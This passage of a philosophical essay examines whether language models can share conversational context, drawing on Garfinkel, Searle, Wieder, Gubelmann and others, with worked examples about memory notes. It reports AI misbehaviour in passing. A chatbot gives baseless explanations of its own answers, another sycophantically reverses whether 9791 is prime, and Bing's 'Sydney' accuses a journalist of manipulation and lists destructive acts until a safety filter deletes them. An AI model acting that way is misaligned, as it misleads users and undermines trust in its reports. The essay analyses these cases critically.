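In *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the philosophers Rachel Sterken and James Kirkpatrick argue that all these remedies create a new problem. They first describe what goes wrong when a conversation outgrows the window. The model may lose the name that "he" refers to, drift off the topic, or contradict itself, for example by recommending two conflicting fixes for the same technical fault.

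Longer windows, summaries, retrieval and memory all have limits. Summaries lose subtle details, and may keep what the model treats as important instead of what the user cares about. Larger windows cost more to run, and the model still has to work out which parts to emphasise. Memory and retrieval depend on how well the search works. When these remedies succeed, the model has material from several situations in its context at once and may mix them up.

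Sterken and Kirkpatrick compare this to context collapse, a term from social media research for what happens when a speaker's separate audiences merge into one. Their example is the civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael, who spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television carried his speeches to both. He then had to choose, and kept the style he used with Black audiences. For chatbots, they imagine a customer who reports a software bug, then asks about a bill and gets troubleshooting steps. Another user talks about philosophy, then about a holiday, but the chatbot keeps bringing up philosophy. They conclude that a chatbot will confuse contexts if it remembers too much and lose track of the conversation if it remembers too little.

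Willison's sign is a small, real example of this. Ruth's case is another kind, in which what she prefers when she is in a hurry and what she prefers when she has a free evening are merged into a single preference.

The measurements support part of the argument. The coding bug that Huang and colleagues traced to an earlier reply appeared within a few turns, so this kind of mix-up doesn't require a long memory. But designers may not have to choose between the two faults, since using a classifier to leave out some of the earlier replies barely hurt the model's performance.

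Designers may be able to avoid this dilemma because, besides changing how much a system remembers, they can keep material apart, label it, or train models to use it more selectively. OpenAI, for example, has offered ChatGPT users projects with a memory separate from their other chats. Separate memory would keep a place name from unrelated conversations out of a dog photo. It wouldn't help Ruth, who would put both of her questions in a project about her pension. Her two conversations differ in how much time she had, and people are unlikely to organise projects that way.

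By Sterken and Kirkpatrick's standards, a good chatbot carries information from one conversation to the next and keeps the shared assumptions of different conversations separate. People usually manage both, so the two requirements are compatible. Sterken and Kirkpatrick are inclined to think the limits are insurmountable in principle, but allow that they may be wrong. They use invented examples and don't show that every way of organising a memory must fail. Their argument is therefore much better evidence that present systems fall short than that no transformer could do better.

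Sterken and Kirkpatrick also argue that prompts are poor substitutes for a context that people build together. In one example, a user tells the model to be a historian of eighteenth-century trade routes and to explain the Silk Road to a high school student in non-technical language. Between people, they say, much of this would go unstated, and the speakers would adjust to each other as they talked. A chatbot user has to state it all in advance, and the model, according to Sterken and Kirkpatrick, then interprets later turns strictly within that frame.

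"Strictly" is too strong. The chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma shows that later turns can change a great deal. But an early frame sometimes lasts too long, as when GPT-5.2 stuck to a reply that the user had already corrected. Users can always add to a prompt or contradict it, so a prompt is static only if the model fails to respond to those changes.

The criticism fits memory better than it fits ordinary prompts, because a user who writes a long prompt at least knows what it says. Ruth's note works like a prompt she never knew she had written, and it applies to every new conversation until somebody deletes it.

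### More input and less shared context

In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that a collapse of context accompanies the growth of context windows and training data. He calls this combination "context frustration", which covers both users' annoyance when their attempts to clarify keep failing and the difficulty of working out who is speaking to whom, when and where.

Gvoždiak's argument draws on Stalnaker, who calls a context defective when the people in a conversation presuppose different things. Between people, such contexts tend towards an equilibrium as the differences come to light. Gvoždiak says this equilibrium is "in principle unattainable" between a person and a language model, because the presuppositions available to each are incommensurable. He concludes that a larger window increases the difference instead of removing it.

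Gvoždiak also thinks that chatbots make it unclear who is speaking. A user may edit a model's reply, feed it back in and send the result to somebody else, so the final text belongs fully to neither the user nor the model. Users respond by setting parts of the context explicitly. For example, they may tell the model to act as a teacher, which implicitly makes them the student even if they are teachers too. He suggests that people may carry such habits into conversations with each other. The closest evidence he cites is a study of YouTube videos that found speakers were using more words typical of ChatGPT, but that is a change in vocabulary, not in how people establish context.

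More input can leave a user and a model with less in common. Suppose Ruth uploads the 400-page rulebook of her pension scheme without reading it. The model's input now contains a lot that Ruth doesn't know, and she can't tell which unstated rules its answer depends on. If she had uploaded a two-page summary she had read, she and the model would have had more shared information to rely on. The effect of extra text therefore depends on whether both sides have access to it and whether each can tell what the other has.

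Context rot and the losses that Laban and colleagues measured support only the claim that more text can make a model worse at a task. The experiments don't measure what the user and the model take for granted together, and Gvoždiak presents no data of his own.

Gvoždiak's claim that the equilibrium is impossible in principle needs a better argument. People never have identical presuppositions either, and according to Clark and Brennan, they need to understand each other only well enough for their current purpose. Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot that she was only in a hurry on Monday, and from then on it gives her full explanations when she asks for them. The two have converged on the point that matters to her, even if they still differ on everything else. Gvoždiak would have to explain why this doesn't count. If he replied that a model doesn't presuppose anything, the size of its window would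 be irrelevant to his argument.

He is more convincing about the work left to users. To get a proper answer on Friday, Ruth may have to write "ignore my preference for short answers". She would first have to guess that there was a description of her to correct, since she hadn't given one herself.

### People rely on notes too

People keep some of their context outside their heads. Doctors read a patient's file before an appointment, and couples check the calendar before they agree to dinner. A human pension adviser might write "likes it brief" on Ruth's card and hurry through her next call. If a note doesn't count as context for a model because somebody wrote it earlier for another purpose, it doesn't count as context for the adviser either. Relying on memory alone isn't always better, since an adviser who took no notes might remember Ruth as abrupt.

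This is a good reply to anyone who objects to stored text as such, but it leaves open what people do with a note when they read it. Garfinkel's assistants could follow the clinic's files only by using what they had picked up about how the clinic worked. The adviser can guess that a colleague wrote the card during a rushed call, and can hear from Ruth's voice that today is different. A model has some of the same resources, since its training data include many examples of people in a hurry and it can infer a good deal about Friday from "explain carefully". It has less to go on than the adviser if the note is undated and the software provides no information about how it was written.

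The two cases also differ in what happens after a mistake. If the adviser is too brief, Ruth can ask why. He mentions the note on her card that she likes brief answers, she tells him about the train, and he crosses the note out. A chatbot can also say that it was following her preference, but it could say this whether or not the note had affected its answer. Erdal's users received many explanations with no such basis.

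The software can do better than the model here, because it records which notes it put into the window and could show them to Ruth without asking the model. The record wouldn't prove that a particular note made the answer short. But the adviser could also be wrong about his own reasons, and the card would still be the obvious thing to correct.

### Memory that users can see and correct

Dourish ended his 2004 paper with design proposals that suit this problem well. He thought designers should spend less effort capturing context for software to act on and more helping people define, negotiate and share it. He offered three lines of work as illustrations, not detailed guidelines.

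One proposal was that systems should display their own context. A computer that has stopped responding may be busy, waiting for the network, or short of memory, and users can't decide what to do unless they know which. Dourish and a colleague were applying this idea to network security. Users want to know whether a connection is secure enough for what they are about to do, rather than secure in the abstract, so the software should show its current state and let them judge.

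A chatbot could do this with a line under Friday's answer saying that it had used a note from Monday about short answers. It matters that the line appears with the answer. If Ruth had checked the note on Monday on a settings page, where many people would expect to find it, it would have looked right to her. It looks wrong only on Friday, next to a request for a careful explanation. This follows from Dourish's own view that relevance emerges as people act, and it means that a complete and accurate list of memories isn't enough.

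Dourish also wanted users to be able to inspect and change how a system works below the surface in the course of ordinary use. He contrasted programs that let users adjust things themselves, but usually only superficial ones such as shortcuts and defaults, with programs that adapt in more fundamental ways but do so on their own. A memory feature can combine the drawbacks of both if users can only turn it on or off and everything else happens automatically. With the kind of system Dourish wanted, Ruth could reply "only when I'm in a hurry" and see the note change. She could also change the rule that produced the note, for instance by having the chatbot ask her before it turns a request into a lasting preference.

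His last example was software that lets people arrange pieces of information freely on a screen, like cards on a table. The program detects piles, columns and clusters, so the organisation develops as people work. In a group, people build on each other's arrangements. A memory designed like this might keep Ruth's original exchanges and let her sort them into groups such as "when I'm travelling" and "when I have a decision to make", a distinction that a field for preferred length couldn't record.

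These proposals would make Ruth look after a database when she wants to know about her pension. If every answer came with a list of twenty notes, she would soon stop reading the notes. Sterken and Kirkpatrick suggest that users instead ask the model something like "What do you think my goal is here?" This is quick and fits naturally into a conversation, and a wrong answer would give Ruth something to correct. But the model would generate new text to answer her, and that text might not match whatever had influenced the earlier reply.

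Software could test that influence directly by running Friday's request several times with the note and several times without it. If the answers were much longer without the note, Ruth would have good evidence of what had gone wrong. Extra runs cost money, so a developer might reserve them for when a note seems to conflict with the request.

Ruth could still dispute the note only after it had affected an answer. People in conversation are often in the same position. A couldn't correct B's reading of the question until B said "Who?" But once A had replied, B had no separate record of the first reading to use again on Friday. A memory feature keeps such a record, so Ruth's correction has to change the note as well as the next answer.

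## Is there something about context that tokens cannot carry?

Suppose engineers fixed everything that went wrong for Ruth. Each of her notes now has a date and a reason, she can see and change the notes, and the window has room for every conversation she has had. Some critics would still say that the chatbot lacks something, for four reasons: nobody can write down everything a remark depends on; text leaves out gesture, gaze and timing; a machine doesn't answer for what it says; and context is a relation between the people talking, which nobody can store. These arguments support different claims, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

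### Can anyone write out the context?

Garfinkel had students write down an ordinary conversation on the left side of a sheet and, on the right, what the speakers understood they were talking about. One student reported telling his wife that their son Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day without anybody lifting him up. She asked whether he had taken Dana to the record store, and he said no, to the shoe repair shop.

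The right side shows how she got from the meter to the record store. Dana was four, and his father was bringing him home from nursery school. She inferred that if Dana fed a meter, the two of them must have stopped somewhere. She knew her husband had been to the record store, but not whether he went before or after he picked Dana up. The explanations are several times as long as the conversation, and they are still incomplete. For her later remark that her husband's loafers badly need new heels, the right side includes the point that he should see to it "pretty soon". A stranger could ask whether that means before the weekend or before winter, and any answer would need explaining in turn.

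The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument about single sentences. If you ask somebody to cut the grass and they slice it like a cake, they have misunderstood you, although "cut" isn't ambiguous. If you order steak and fried potatoes in a restaurant, you assume the steak won't be delivered to your house or encased in concrete. You could add these conditions to your order, but the extra words would depend on further assumptions. Searle concluded that a sentence has a definite meaning only against a background of assumptions and practices, which the sentence's meaning can't include.

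Applied to language models, the argument is:

1. What a remark means depends on assumptions that nobody has stated.
2. Nobody can state all of them, because each statement depends on further assumptions.
3. A language model has only what somebody has stated.

So a model always lacks part of what the meaning depends on.

The argument is weak in claiming that a model has only what somebody has stated, which is true of the window but leaves out the model's weights. People couldn't manage with a list of assumptions either, because interpreting the list would take further assumptions. Searle thought that know-how stops this regress. We know how to open doors, books, eyes and wounds, and we understand "open" differently each time. We have no practice of opening the sun, so we wouldn't know what to do if asked to. If know-how stops the regress for people, training might give a model something that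 stops it too. A current chatbot will suggest a mower for cutting grass and a knife for cutting cake, although nobody has put Searle's assumptions in its window. Searle wouldn't have welcomed this use of his work, since he denied that running a program could amount to understanding.

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) explains how text alone could teach something like this know-how. He follows pragmatist philosophers, who think that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them, rather than from a mapping between words and things. People who follow these norms leave patterns in what they write, and he argues that a model can infer the norms from those patterns.

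Gubelmann was responding to the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols inside a mind or a machine come to stand for anything outside it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models face a version of this problem, because the vectors they process are only numbers. According to Gubelmann, Mollo and Millière also think that training on human feedback can solve it. He replies that there is nothing to solve until someone gives a good reason to treat the vectors as symbols. The regress argument works only if both sides are wrong, because on either account training can supply something that isn't in the context window.

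People write about what happens when somebody breaks a norm. They complain that a friend ignored their greeting, and the friend apologises or makes an excuse. A model trained on such text has evidence about which departures from the usual pattern people treat as wrong and which they treat as merely unusual. A critic who again raised the distinction that Rudaz and colleagues drew between following a norm and reproducing a pattern would have to account for this evidence.

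As evidence, Gubelmann cites models' repeated success at language tasks that researchers thought were beyond them. He predicts that there is no limit in principle to how well they can perform. Their success fits his account, but it doesn't show that it came from inferring norms. He leaves open whether models understand anything.

Another of Garfinkel's exercises suggests that people don't want a complete list anyway. He told students to ask friends and relatives to clarify ordinary remarks, and 23 students reported 25 cases. When one woman's husband said he was tired, she asked whether he meant physically, mentally or just bored, and then whether it was his muscles or his bones. He told her not to be so technical. When she did the same with a remark about old films, he told her to drop dead. Garfinkel concluded that people insist on being able to leave things vague, and treat a demand for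 more as a breach. So a chatbot that questioned Ruth until she had stated everything wouldn't be having an ordinary conversation with her.

The regress argument gives some support to the conceptual claim. A text can't contain everything that somebody needs to apply it, whether it is a list of sensor readings or the note that Ruth prefers short answers. But a running model has its weights as well as the text. The argument establishes a limit on transformers only if somebody can identify know-how that no amount of training could provide. Some of what the husband and wife relied on was ordinary information, such as the shoelace he had broken a few days earlier. A model wouldn't know about the shoelace, but neither would a neighbour, and one sentence could tell either of them.

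### Gesture, gaze and timing

When Guillaume held up three fingers behind the phone conversation about the card game, he corrected ChatGPT for the people at the table without typing or saying anything. The argument from missing channels starts with cases like this:

1. People produce context partly through gesture, gaze and timing.
2. Text leaves these out.

So a system that receives only text lacks part of what people use to produce context.

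Lawrence Wieder, one of Garfinkel's first students, compared the computer's position in 1971 to that of a blind man in a straitjacket who can deal with the world only by hearing and speaking. Brigitte Nerlich quotes the comparison in *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry*. A man in that position could still have a conversation. Tony and Marsha couldn't see each other when they discussed the stolen car top, and Joe couldn't see the radio host. People who type to each other can't hear a tone of voice either, but they still notice misunderstandings and sort them out. Conversation therefore doesn't require seeing or hearing the other person, though losing either can make misunderstandings harder to catch.

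Engineers can also turn the missing signals into tokens. For speech, software can cut the recording into short slices and replace each slice with the nearest entry in a learned catalogue of sounds. If each slice lasts 80 milliseconds, the 0.4-second silence after Joe's complaint about the government becomes five slices and the later 0.8-second silence becomes ten. A model could then learn that the two silences tend to lead to different things. For video, software can divide each frame into small squares and turn each square into a vector. Somebody still has to choose the length of the slices and where to point the camera, so the input will always leave things out, as people's eyes and ears do.

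A system can receive a signal and still misinterpret it. When Emma said "oui" and "d'accord" to encourage ChatGPT's voice mode to keep reading, it detected the words and stopped. It probably relied on her pauses and ignored why she was speaking. The recordings date from 2025 and cover only one product, so later voice systems may do better. They are evidence of how one company designed turn-taking, rather than of the limits of tokens.

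The way an interface handles turns can also exclude whole ways of talking. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, point out that allowing one speaker per turn reflects Western ideas about conversation. Speakers of Kaluli, in Papua New Guinea, prefer talk in which several voices overlap. An interface that made them wait for each other would lose something important even if it recorded every word. But developers chose the one-speaker rule, and a model that processes several streams of sound at once wouldn't need it.

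Would more channels help a model understand what words mean? The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about this in 2020. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. They thought the octopus would give itself away when the other islander, under attack from a bear, asked how to defend herself with some sticks, because it had never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

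Gubelmann replies that the octopus might need more messages rather than a different kind of input. If it had also listened to two experts who constantly discussed fighting off bears with sticks, it could give excellent advice. Most people have handled a stick but couldn't give useful advice about fighting a bear with one. The example makes the practical need for another kind of input much less obvious, though it doesn't show that the octopus would understand its own advice.

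Adding channels also doesn't satisfy people whose objection is conceptual. In his best-known argument against machine understanding, from 1980, Searle imagines himself in a room with a rule book that lets him answer questions in Chinese, a language he can't read. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he only matches shapes. Some critics suggested putting the room inside a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle would then receive more shapes he didn't understand. Durt says much the same about sensors for a language model. The argument from missing channels therefore supports only the claim that present systems fall short if they lack those channels or use them badly.

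### Does a model answer for what it says?

Wieder's 1971 chapter, as Nerlich summarises it, contains a more serious argument. Wieder borrowed a method from Schutz, the philosopher who had influenced Garfinkel. In this method, a researcher takes a theory about people, imagines puppets that do only what the theory allows for, and asks what their society would be like. This shows what the theory leaves out of real people's lives.

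Wieder tried this on a theory in which a word's meaning is just a rule that links it to a set of features. "Uncle", for example, means male, one generation above, and so on. The theory has no world outside language to check this against. The puppets in this society can only talk. A thing has whatever features somebody says it has, so lying is impossible. As Wieder put it, "I said it, therefore it is." The puppets don't speak from any particular place, so they have no use for "here" and "there". They also don't understand one another, since each only produces a stream of talk alongside the others. Wieder wrote that this theory suits computers, which treat all input as marks.

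Wieder also considered a theory in which people can check the world before they name something. They look for something round, red and shiny, and call it an apple. He called names used this way "tokens", a sense unrelated to a language model's tokens. He thought this theory still left out how people manage to name things on a particular occasion. They do it in front of others, who can object that the thing is a tomato, and the person who named it may lose face.

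Nerlich thinks both criticisms apply to language models. She calls them "the most sophisticated marks-processors ever built", and says that the way they fit words to situations is hidden, unaccountable and closed to correction by somebody who is there with them. Her objection gives us this argument:

1. To take part in producing context, a party must answer for what it does to others who have a stake in the matter.
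2. A language model doesn't answer for what it produces.

So a model doesn't take part in producing context, however much text it receives.

Users correct models all the time, and the model's next reply often changes, so the complaint that nobody can correct a model is not literally true. Some chatbots resemble the puppets for the opposite reason, because they accept almost any correction. ChatGPT changed its answer about whether 9791 is prime each time the user expressed doubt, which came close to treating something as true because somebody had said it.

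Jones and colleagues analyse a conversation that went differently. In February 2023, the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose published the transcript of a long chat with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, internally code-named Sydney. When he asked for its code name, the chatbot refused, but apologised and gave a reason, as people usually do when they turn down a request. Roose then asked about its secret wishes and repeatedly called himself its friend. When the chatbot asked about him, he changed the subject. It eventually accused him of being pushy and manipulative, and he apologised.

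Later the chatbot asked, "Can I tell you a secret?" B took A's question about the guests to be this kind of turn. The secret was that the chatbot loved Roose. This time he accused it of manipulation. Jones and colleagues point out that Roose had been asking for secrets and offering friendship from early on, although he had described the declaration as coming out of nowhere.

Roose and the chatbot each challenged the other, and each apologised at some point. Some readers blamed Roose for the way he treated the chatbot. Wieder's puppets couldn't have had this argument, because they can't dispute what somebody says. The transcript is a single conversation that became famous because it was so strange, but it shows that a language model could already produce the turns people use to hold each other to account, and respond to them in ways that readers found intelligible.

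It is less clear who or what was answering Roose. Twice the chatbot listed destructive things it might do, and the list then vanished from the screen. Jones and colleagues treat this as repair, in which the system took back something inappropriate, and they attribute the argument that followed to Roose's refusal to let the matter drop. Roose called the deletion a safety override. If a separate filter deleted the text, the language model didn't take anything back and may have had no information about why the list disappeared. This possibility is easy to overlook because the single name "Sydney" is used for the whole system.

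A critic could accept everything in the transcript and still say that producing the right turns isn't enough. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this objection to Gubelmann. It distinguishes taking part in norms, which requires experience, intentionality and accountability, from being something that people use when they take part in them. Gubelmann draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, and the paper points out that Brandom expects speakers to give reasons, make commitments and take responsibility for them. A model could learn a norm perfectly without being subject to it, just as someone who knows all the rules of a club but isn't a member can't be fined for breaking one.

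Gvoždiak observes that Searle and Gubelmann both argue from how people use language. Searle holds that a model isn't the kind of thing that can enter into the relations with people that language use involves, while Gubelmann emphasises that the norms of language use leave traces a model can learn. Both could be right, because a model could learn from the traces of a practice without belonging to it.

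A model that could explain itself and change its answers would still lack some things, including a connection between its explanation and what happened. The chatbot's confession about the invented websites lacked this connection. Better records could partly provide it.

Corrections to people also tend to last. If a child calls the man next door her uncle and someone explains that he isn't, she will probably get it right with other people the next day. A model may carry a user's correction into that user's later chats through memory, but it may make the same mistake with another user a minute later.

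Responsibility is harder to supply. Suppose B promises A to bring six chairs on Saturday and forgets. A can be annoyed, B owes an apology, and their friends may stop relying on B for chairs. A chatbot could keep a record of a promise and produce an apology for breaking it. But it has no friendships at risk, and if anyone had to pay for the missing chairs, it would presumably be the company that ran it or the person who relied on it.

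But how much B has to lose can't be what matters. A call-centre worker on her last day may not care what anyone thinks of her, but she can still notice that a caller has misunderstood and correct the mistake. The critic can answer that callers would be justified in blaming her if she didn't bother, and that a participant must be someone others can justifiably blame. Recordings can show whether people blame a machine, but not whether they are justified in doing so.

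The argument from accountability can support two of the three claims, depending on how much accountability requires. Chatbots that give baseless explanations, or that agree with whatever the user says last, are evidence that present systems fall short. If taking part requires being properly open to blame, and a machine can't be, the argument supports the conceptual claim. It doesn't support the claim that no transformer could do better, because attention doesn't prevent a system from keeping its commitments, and replacing attention wouldn't give the system a reputation to lose.

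### Where would the context be?

A owes B ten pounds, and both have written it down. When A pays by bank transfer, the debt ends, but the notes and both people's memories may not change until somebody checks. The notes and memories are records of the debt, which is a relation between A and B.

Ethnomethodologists think of achieved context as a relation too. After A says "I've no idea", the question about the guests no longer counts as leading up to news. B may still remember having heard it that way, and a transformer's internal states at the question still reflect what they reflected before. The change is in what A and B can now expect of each other. The comparison with a debt is imperfect, because the question's standing changes only once B has heard A's answer, whereas a bank transfer can go through while B is asleep.

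Garfinkel gave another reason to deny that people understand each other by having matching contents in their heads. The husband and wife were each prepared to wait for the next remark to find out what the last one had been about. Even if you could stop the conversation and compare lists of what each had in mind, the lists would leave out part of what they were talking about, because it was still to come. He contrasted this way of understanding with "precoded entries on a memory drum", a fixed set of meanings from which a listener selects one.

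The argument is short:

1. Achieved context is a relation between parties, which changes as they act.
2. A store can hold a record of a relation, but not the relation.

So no store holds achieved context.

The argument works given the definition, and it is the best argument for the conceptual claim that stored text is the wrong kind of thing to be context in the sociologists' sense. But it applies to every store, including a brain. If a language model can't have achieved context because it has only a window and weights, then B can't have it either, because B has only a memory.

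B is a person who listens, answers and expects things of A, as well as a store. This changes the question from what a language model contains to whether it can be one of the parties, which the argument about stores doesn't answer. If the relation between A and B can exist without being inside either of them, then its not being inside a model is no reason to deny that the model could stand in such a relation.

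The sources disagree about whether a model can be a participant in conversation. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* describes models as systems that people use in their linguistic practices, never as participants. Jones and colleagues think speakers build meaning together out of words, conventions and circumstances, so they argue that a model with enough skill could be an active partner even if it had no intentions or other inner states. To choose between these positions, we need to decide what a participant has to be, which takes us back to accountability.

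When Ruth's human adviser retires, he can hand her file to a colleague. The file doesn't contain the understanding Ruth had with him, but the colleague can continue that understanding by acting on it. If Ruth says "the same as last time", he checks what that was and does it, and she can object if he gets it wrong. Similarly, copying a chat history into a new model transfers a record, but what Ruth had established continues only if the new model's replies keep to it.

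People may produce a good deal of context around a machine even when it isn't a participant, as the card players did when they made fun of ChatGPT together.

### Can the two fields work together?

Conversation analysts and AI researchers may mean such different things by "context" that they can't usefully disagree about it. *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence* (Reeves, 2021) raises this possibility. Reeves, a computer scientist who works in the ethnomethodological tradition, takes it from a later paper by Wieder, who argued in 1993 that two research programmes can differ so much in their basic ideas that they have no basis for a meaningful exchange.

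Reeves was writing before ChatGPT, and he offers more questions than answers. He describes an earlier ethnomethodological critique, by Graham Button and colleagues, that treats claims about intelligent machines as category mistakes. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this term for putting something in the wrong logical category, as when a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries asks to see the university. On this view, the claims are "not even wrong", so more impressive machines wouldn't make them any truer.

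Reeves attributes part of the trouble to vocabulary. AI researchers give a technical sense to a familiar word such as "learning" or "recognition", and when a machine does well by the technical standard, people understand the result in the everyday sense. He suspects that a modest word like "parsing" may be harder to deal with than the question of whether machines can think, which is obviously debatable. "Context", "attention" and "memory" also have technical senses that people confuse with the everyday ones.

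If the two fields were incommensurable, neither could use evidence against the other. Neither a high score on a conversation test nor a collection of chatbot failures could show whether a model achieves context. Ethnomethodologists who publish such failures must think that some comparison is possible, and on narrower questions it clearly is. For example, a conversation analyst can tell an engineer that "oui" in the middle of a reading means "go on", and the engineer can change the software without either of them deciding what understanding is.

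This is roughly what Reeves calls the service mode, in which analysts supply findings alongside the engineers' work. He also describes evangelism, in which they try to win engineers over to their approach, and hybrid work, in which ethnomethodologists learn the technical skills and study how engineers make AI systems work. Another option is to keep criticising the concepts. Reeves is wary of service and evangelism because researchers in human-computer interaction turned Suchman's critique into what they called "situated action theory" and placed it among their other theories. He admits he often wonders whether new studies add much to what she already showed.

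He also warns about what he calls "agentification", in which people come to see a system as a marvel that works by itself and forget everyone who keeps it working. Asking whether a chatbot is a party to a conversation can have this effect, because it draws attention to the model and away from the engineers who decided how long a pause should be, the raters who preferred confident answers, and the users who supply the corrections.

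Jones and colleagues are more hopeful. They come from anthropology, science and technology studies, and computer science at MIT, and propose a joint field called cultural interpretability. Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the patterns it has learned. Linguistic anthropologists study how people's ways of speaking depend on their culture and help maintain it. Researchers in the joint field would study how models represent conventions such as politeness, and would judge models' replies on accuracy, fluency, and whether they suit the people the models are talking to.

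They suggest three topics to start with. The first is how languages differ in what speakers must express. Some languages, for example, require speakers to indicate how they know what they are reporting, which matters if people use chatbots as sources of information. The second is variation within a language, including whose dialect a chatbot should use by default. The third is indexicality, especially how word choice can mark two speakers as friends, strangers or opponents. Roose's lower-case typing suggested a casual chat, and the chatbot's constant emojis matched it.

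So far this is a proposal with one worked example. Jones and colleagues had only the transcript, and they call their explanation of the declaration of love a conjecture because they had no access to the model's internal workings. In an experiment, researchers could put A's question to an open model after two different openings, one suggesting that A has news and the other that A wants information. They could then copy the internal states from one conversation into the other, as Prakash and colleagues did with the stories about drinks, and see whether the reply changed from "Who?" to a list of names. If it did, the model would have learned something about how such questions work that nobody had listed for it. That would help to answer the regress argument, though not the argument from accountability.

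An ethnomethodologist might object that looking for culture inside a model again treats context as something stored. Jones and colleagues can reply that they are looking for the model's skill, and that what its words mean in a conversation still depends on what the other person does with them. The same distinction applies to people. A neuroscientist might find out how B's brain recognises a pre-announcement, but to learn what "Who?" did that evening, she would also need to know that A replied, "I've no idea."
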